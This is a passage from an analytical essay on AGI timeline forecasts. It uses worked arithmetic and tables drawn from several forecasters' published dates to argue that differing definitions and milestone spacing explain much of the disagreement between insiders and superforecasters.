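If the insider talks about the low threshold and the forecaster answers a question about the high one, their published dates are 2029 and 2060, a gap of 31 years. We can put them on the same threshold by moving either person:

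| Who changes threshold | Definition effect | Same-question gap |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster, from high to low | 22 years (71%) | 9 years (29%) |
| The insider, from low to high | 4 years (13%) | 27 years (87%) |

Both rows are correct, so no single percentage of the gap is "due to wording". A writer could use the first row to make the dispute look like a matter of wording, or the second to make it look real.

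The rows differ by 18 years, the difference between the two spacings. The gap has three parts. The two people disagree by 9 years about the low threshold, and both accept at least 4 years between the thresholds. The other 18 years are a real disagreement about how AI will develop, but that disagreement affects the comparison only because the two people used different thresholds. Averaging the rows would attribute 13 years to the definition and 18 to belief, but only by splitting the 18 disputed years equally between them.

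The percentages also depend on how we measure the gap. Counting from 2026, the insider expects to wait 3 years for the low threshold and 7 for the high one, while the forecaster expects to wait 12 and 34. The forecaster's wait is therefore 4 times as long for the low threshold and 4.9 times as long for the high one, which are similar ratios. If we compare waits by their ratios, using logarithms so that the parts add up, the definition accounts for 43% of the gap in the first row and 35% in the second, so the two rows are much closer together than before.

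Real forecasters may differ in this proportional way. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers then at Epoch, whose timelines for key milestones differed by factors of two or three. For US economic growth above 5% a year, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as 2055 to 2060 and Barnett's as 2035 to 2040. If one person always expects to wait three times as long as another, they will be 2 years apart on something the faster one expects in 1 year, and 24 years apart on something the faster one expects in 12 years. They could seem to disagree only about the distant future, even though they differ by the same factor on both events.

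### Forecasters who have dated several milestones

The best test of the spacing argument comes from people who have dated more than one threshold. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a sequence of thresholds. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition of superintelligence below.

| Milestone | Meaning |
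|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

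*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's April 2026 median for the automated coder at mid-2028. When a reader asked whether the project saw an even chance of top-expert-dominating AI by July 2029, including AI that could design and program a robot good enough to win a university competition, the answer was yes. That date must be Kokotajlo's, because his co-author Eli Lifland didn't expect even the automated coder until mid-2030. Kokotajlo therefore expected only about a year between AI that replaces programmers and AI that equals experts in every field.

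Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead differ more from one another on a single milestone than Kokotajlo's own dates differ between milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives their median dates for the automated coder as November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo and Lifland are 26 months apart on one definition, about twice the one-year gap between Kokotajlo's dates for two definitions. In the XPT, by contrast, the choice of definition affected forecasts more than whether the forecaster was a superforecaster or an expert.

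By November the spacing had shrunk to months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will also arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli objects that this is evidence only about automating AI research. Someone who expects progress to stall between a superhuman AI researcher and expert-level AI in every field has no reason to expect the second any sooner.

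The project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Superforecasters predicting when AGI will exist have to allow for regulation, wars and other delays, so the spacing between their dates would probably be wider even if they agreed with Kokotajlo about the technology.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts his dates much further apart. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil works for a leading AI company and Kokotajlo no longer does, so insiders don't all expect a short spacing.

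Erdil says that their main difference is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI repeatedly improves AI research without needing more chips. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both agree that this isn't a huge difference in probability, yet their headline dates are 13 years apart. A median can jump like this when a forecaster is weighing two very different futures, one in which all the thresholds arrive together and one in which they arrive slowly. The median date for a high threshold moves from the slow future to the fast one once the fast one's probability passes 50%. A forecaster with a late median may therefore still see a substantial chance that all the thresholds will arrive together.

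Erdil's forecasts have been on the late side for years, though his dates have moved. Habryka's *AI Timelines* records a 2023 discussion in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on growing computing power had captured most of what mattered, and said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he fully trusted such models. He was more sceptical of larger claimed effects, doubting a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use more than the automation of remote work. This kind of doubt would push a forecaster's dates for different thresholds further apart, even if the forecaster had no particular bottleneck in mind.

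People who expect a long gap between weaker and stronger versions of AGI have good reason to define the term carefully. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company with Erdil, said that the date of a "drop-in remote worker" depended on whether it had to do everything a remote worker does or only most of it. Erdil replied that he meant literally everything. Someone who expects both within a couple of years has little reason to distinguish them, which may partly explain why company leaders are so casual about what they mean by AGI.

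### Cotra and Lee on AI that doesn't need people

Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a much higher threshold, "self-sufficient AI", in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee). Such an AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. It would need to operate mines, power plants, chip factories and the robots that maintain them.

Cotra thinks such AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. But Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within 10 years. That isn't a median, so we can't calculate the exact gap between his dates for the two thresholds, but it could easily be decades. On a question about cognitive ability alone, he and Cotra might give similar dates.

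Lee's reasons come from watching how slowly robots spread. Sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and they still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid robot prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. But he thinks AI could run a society a decade or more before it became self-sufficient, if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He guesses this would require tens of millions of people.

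Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and that companies will automate physical and digital work in parallel. Robert Wiblin, writing up a podcast with her, reports that she expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s, with rapid change afterward. If she gives self-sufficient AI an even chance of arriving by the mid-2030s, her forecasts for the two milestones are roughly five years apart. Cotra has noticed that people's views on AI risk are closely related to how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology.

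### What forecasters expect once AI can do research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested these beliefs more directly in a pilot study published soon after the release of GPT-5. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones.

In one question, about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, participants gave the chance that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. A model that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold increase.

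| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | More than 18% | Less than 0.5% |

When participants assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, superforecasters more than doubled their forecast for acceleration, which almost eliminated the difference between the groups. METR concludes that seeing AI reach this milestone would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But the groups still differed when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

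The experts' median barely moved, which is surprising because a person who expects AI to speed up AI research should care whether it can do the research. The deadline may partly explain this. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about the start of 2027, which leaves little time for a new ability to have its effect. Someone who expected a large acceleration from 2028 onward could still have given a low probability.

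The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. Both forecast the chances of extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar factors, but the gap remained. Tripling a 0.4% chance gives 1.2%, while tripling an 18% chance gives 54%. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the effects.

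The two groups could therefore give similar dates for thresholds based on ability and very different dates for thresholds based on economic or social effects. In the XPT, too, their odds were furthest apart on the threshold defined by economic growth.

Eighteen people are too few to settle the question. Some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could have changed a median substantially. The eight experts also weren't the kind of insiders whose forecasts produce the headline gap. METR chose them for their research or forecasting experience with AI, and only five had research experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in a relevant field.

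### Similar accuracy on benchmarks

If people disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, those who expect AGI early could be just as good at predicting the next year's AI test scores as those who expect it late. Epoch AI checked this in a review of a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

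The median forecasts were good overall. Respondents predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were 7 points too high on a set of real programming problems and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. On the benchmarks related to AI research, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on average (a score of −0.014) than people who expected it later (0.059). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

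Epoch AI points out that people who forecast a late date for full automation needn't expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may instead think that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, which is an important difference between Erdil and Lifland. Someone with that view could see AI pass many benchmarks without changing their forecast.

But equally accurate groups can make different forecasts. People with earlier HLMI dates tended to predict higher scores, so one group could have been too high about as often as the other was too low. The people with later dates also weren't much like the XPT's superforecasters. They had signed up mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and 90% of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

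Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This is evidence against a long delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability affecting the economy, because slow adoption should have made revenue lag behind benchmark scores. But the evidence covers only three companies' sales over one year, and a threshold like 15% growth in world output would require effects hundreds of times larger.

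### Putting everyone on one definition

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tries to make AGI forecasts comparable by plotting 15 of them under one definition, which is that most purely cognitive labor "is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The forecasters include Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil and the Metaculus community.

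FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, used dates people had already published instead of asking them that question. It included forecasts whose definitions seemed close enough, though it admitted that for some this was "a bit of a stretch". Hassabis, for example, requires every human cognitive ability, which is considerably more than most cognitive labor. The chart therefore relabels forecasts but keeps their original dates.

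Relabeling causes little error for someone with a short spacing. If the common definition is the low threshold in the earlier example, plotting the insider's high-threshold date of 2033 is 4 years too late, while plotting the forecaster's high-threshold date of 2060 is 22 years too late. Subtracting the insider's 4-year spacing from the forecaster's date would move it only to 2056, still 18 years too late. A proper conversion needs each person's own spacing, which most have never published. The errors will tend to be largest for the people with the latest dates, so the chart could exaggerate how far apart forecasters are, or understate it if those people had used easier definitions.

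The chart is more reliable for its main purpose, showing how views have changed. If a forecaster keeps the same definition and the same spacing, the error is the same in each forecast and cancels when we subtract one from another. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. FutureSearch assigns each forecast to one of four points in time, so a change made in January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The chart doesn't include a panel of superforecasters.

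### Do the groups agree about the first threshold?

The spacing argument matters less if superforecasters and insiders already disagree widely about the low threshold. Suppose the invented forecaster had said 2050 for the low threshold instead of 2038. The forecaster's spacing would then be 10 years, and the 31-year gap would divide into 10 years from definition and 21 from belief, or 4 and 27, depending on how we did the sum. Either way, definition would explain less than a third of the gap.

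In 2022 this was a serious objection, because the XPT superforecasters expected slow progress even on near-term tests such as the Mathematical Olympiad. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that by spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks slightly sooner than experts did. Comparing those answers with the same groups' AGI dates gives a rough measure of the gap each group expects between eight-hour tasks and AGI. Kokotajlo didn't answer the same questions, but we can estimate his date for eight-hour tasks. In May 2026 METR credited a model with tasks of about 3.1 hours, and Kokotajlo thought the length was doubling every four months. At that rate, reaching eight hours takes log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings, or between five and six months.

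| Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | Expert-level AI | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2026 (estimated) | July 2029 | Under 3 years |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2028 | 2047, if before 2100 | 19 years |
| LEAP experts | 2030 | 2050, if before 2100 | 20 years |

Kokotajlo and the superforecasters are one or two years apart on the software tasks and about 18 years apart on expert-level AI, so most of their disagreement is about how long it will take to get from the first to the second. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price and convince most of the panel, while Kokotajlo's top-expert-dominating AI has to be better at its work but only has to exist. LEAP's experts expect almost the same interval as the superforecasters, so expecting a long one isn't peculiar to people who won forecasting tournaments.

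Some disagreement about the first threshold probably remains. Todd found that superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than experts have. Some researchers at AI companies also expect AI to automate AI research sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did in April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody has published a median forecast from AI company staff for a low threshold that superforecasters have also forecast.
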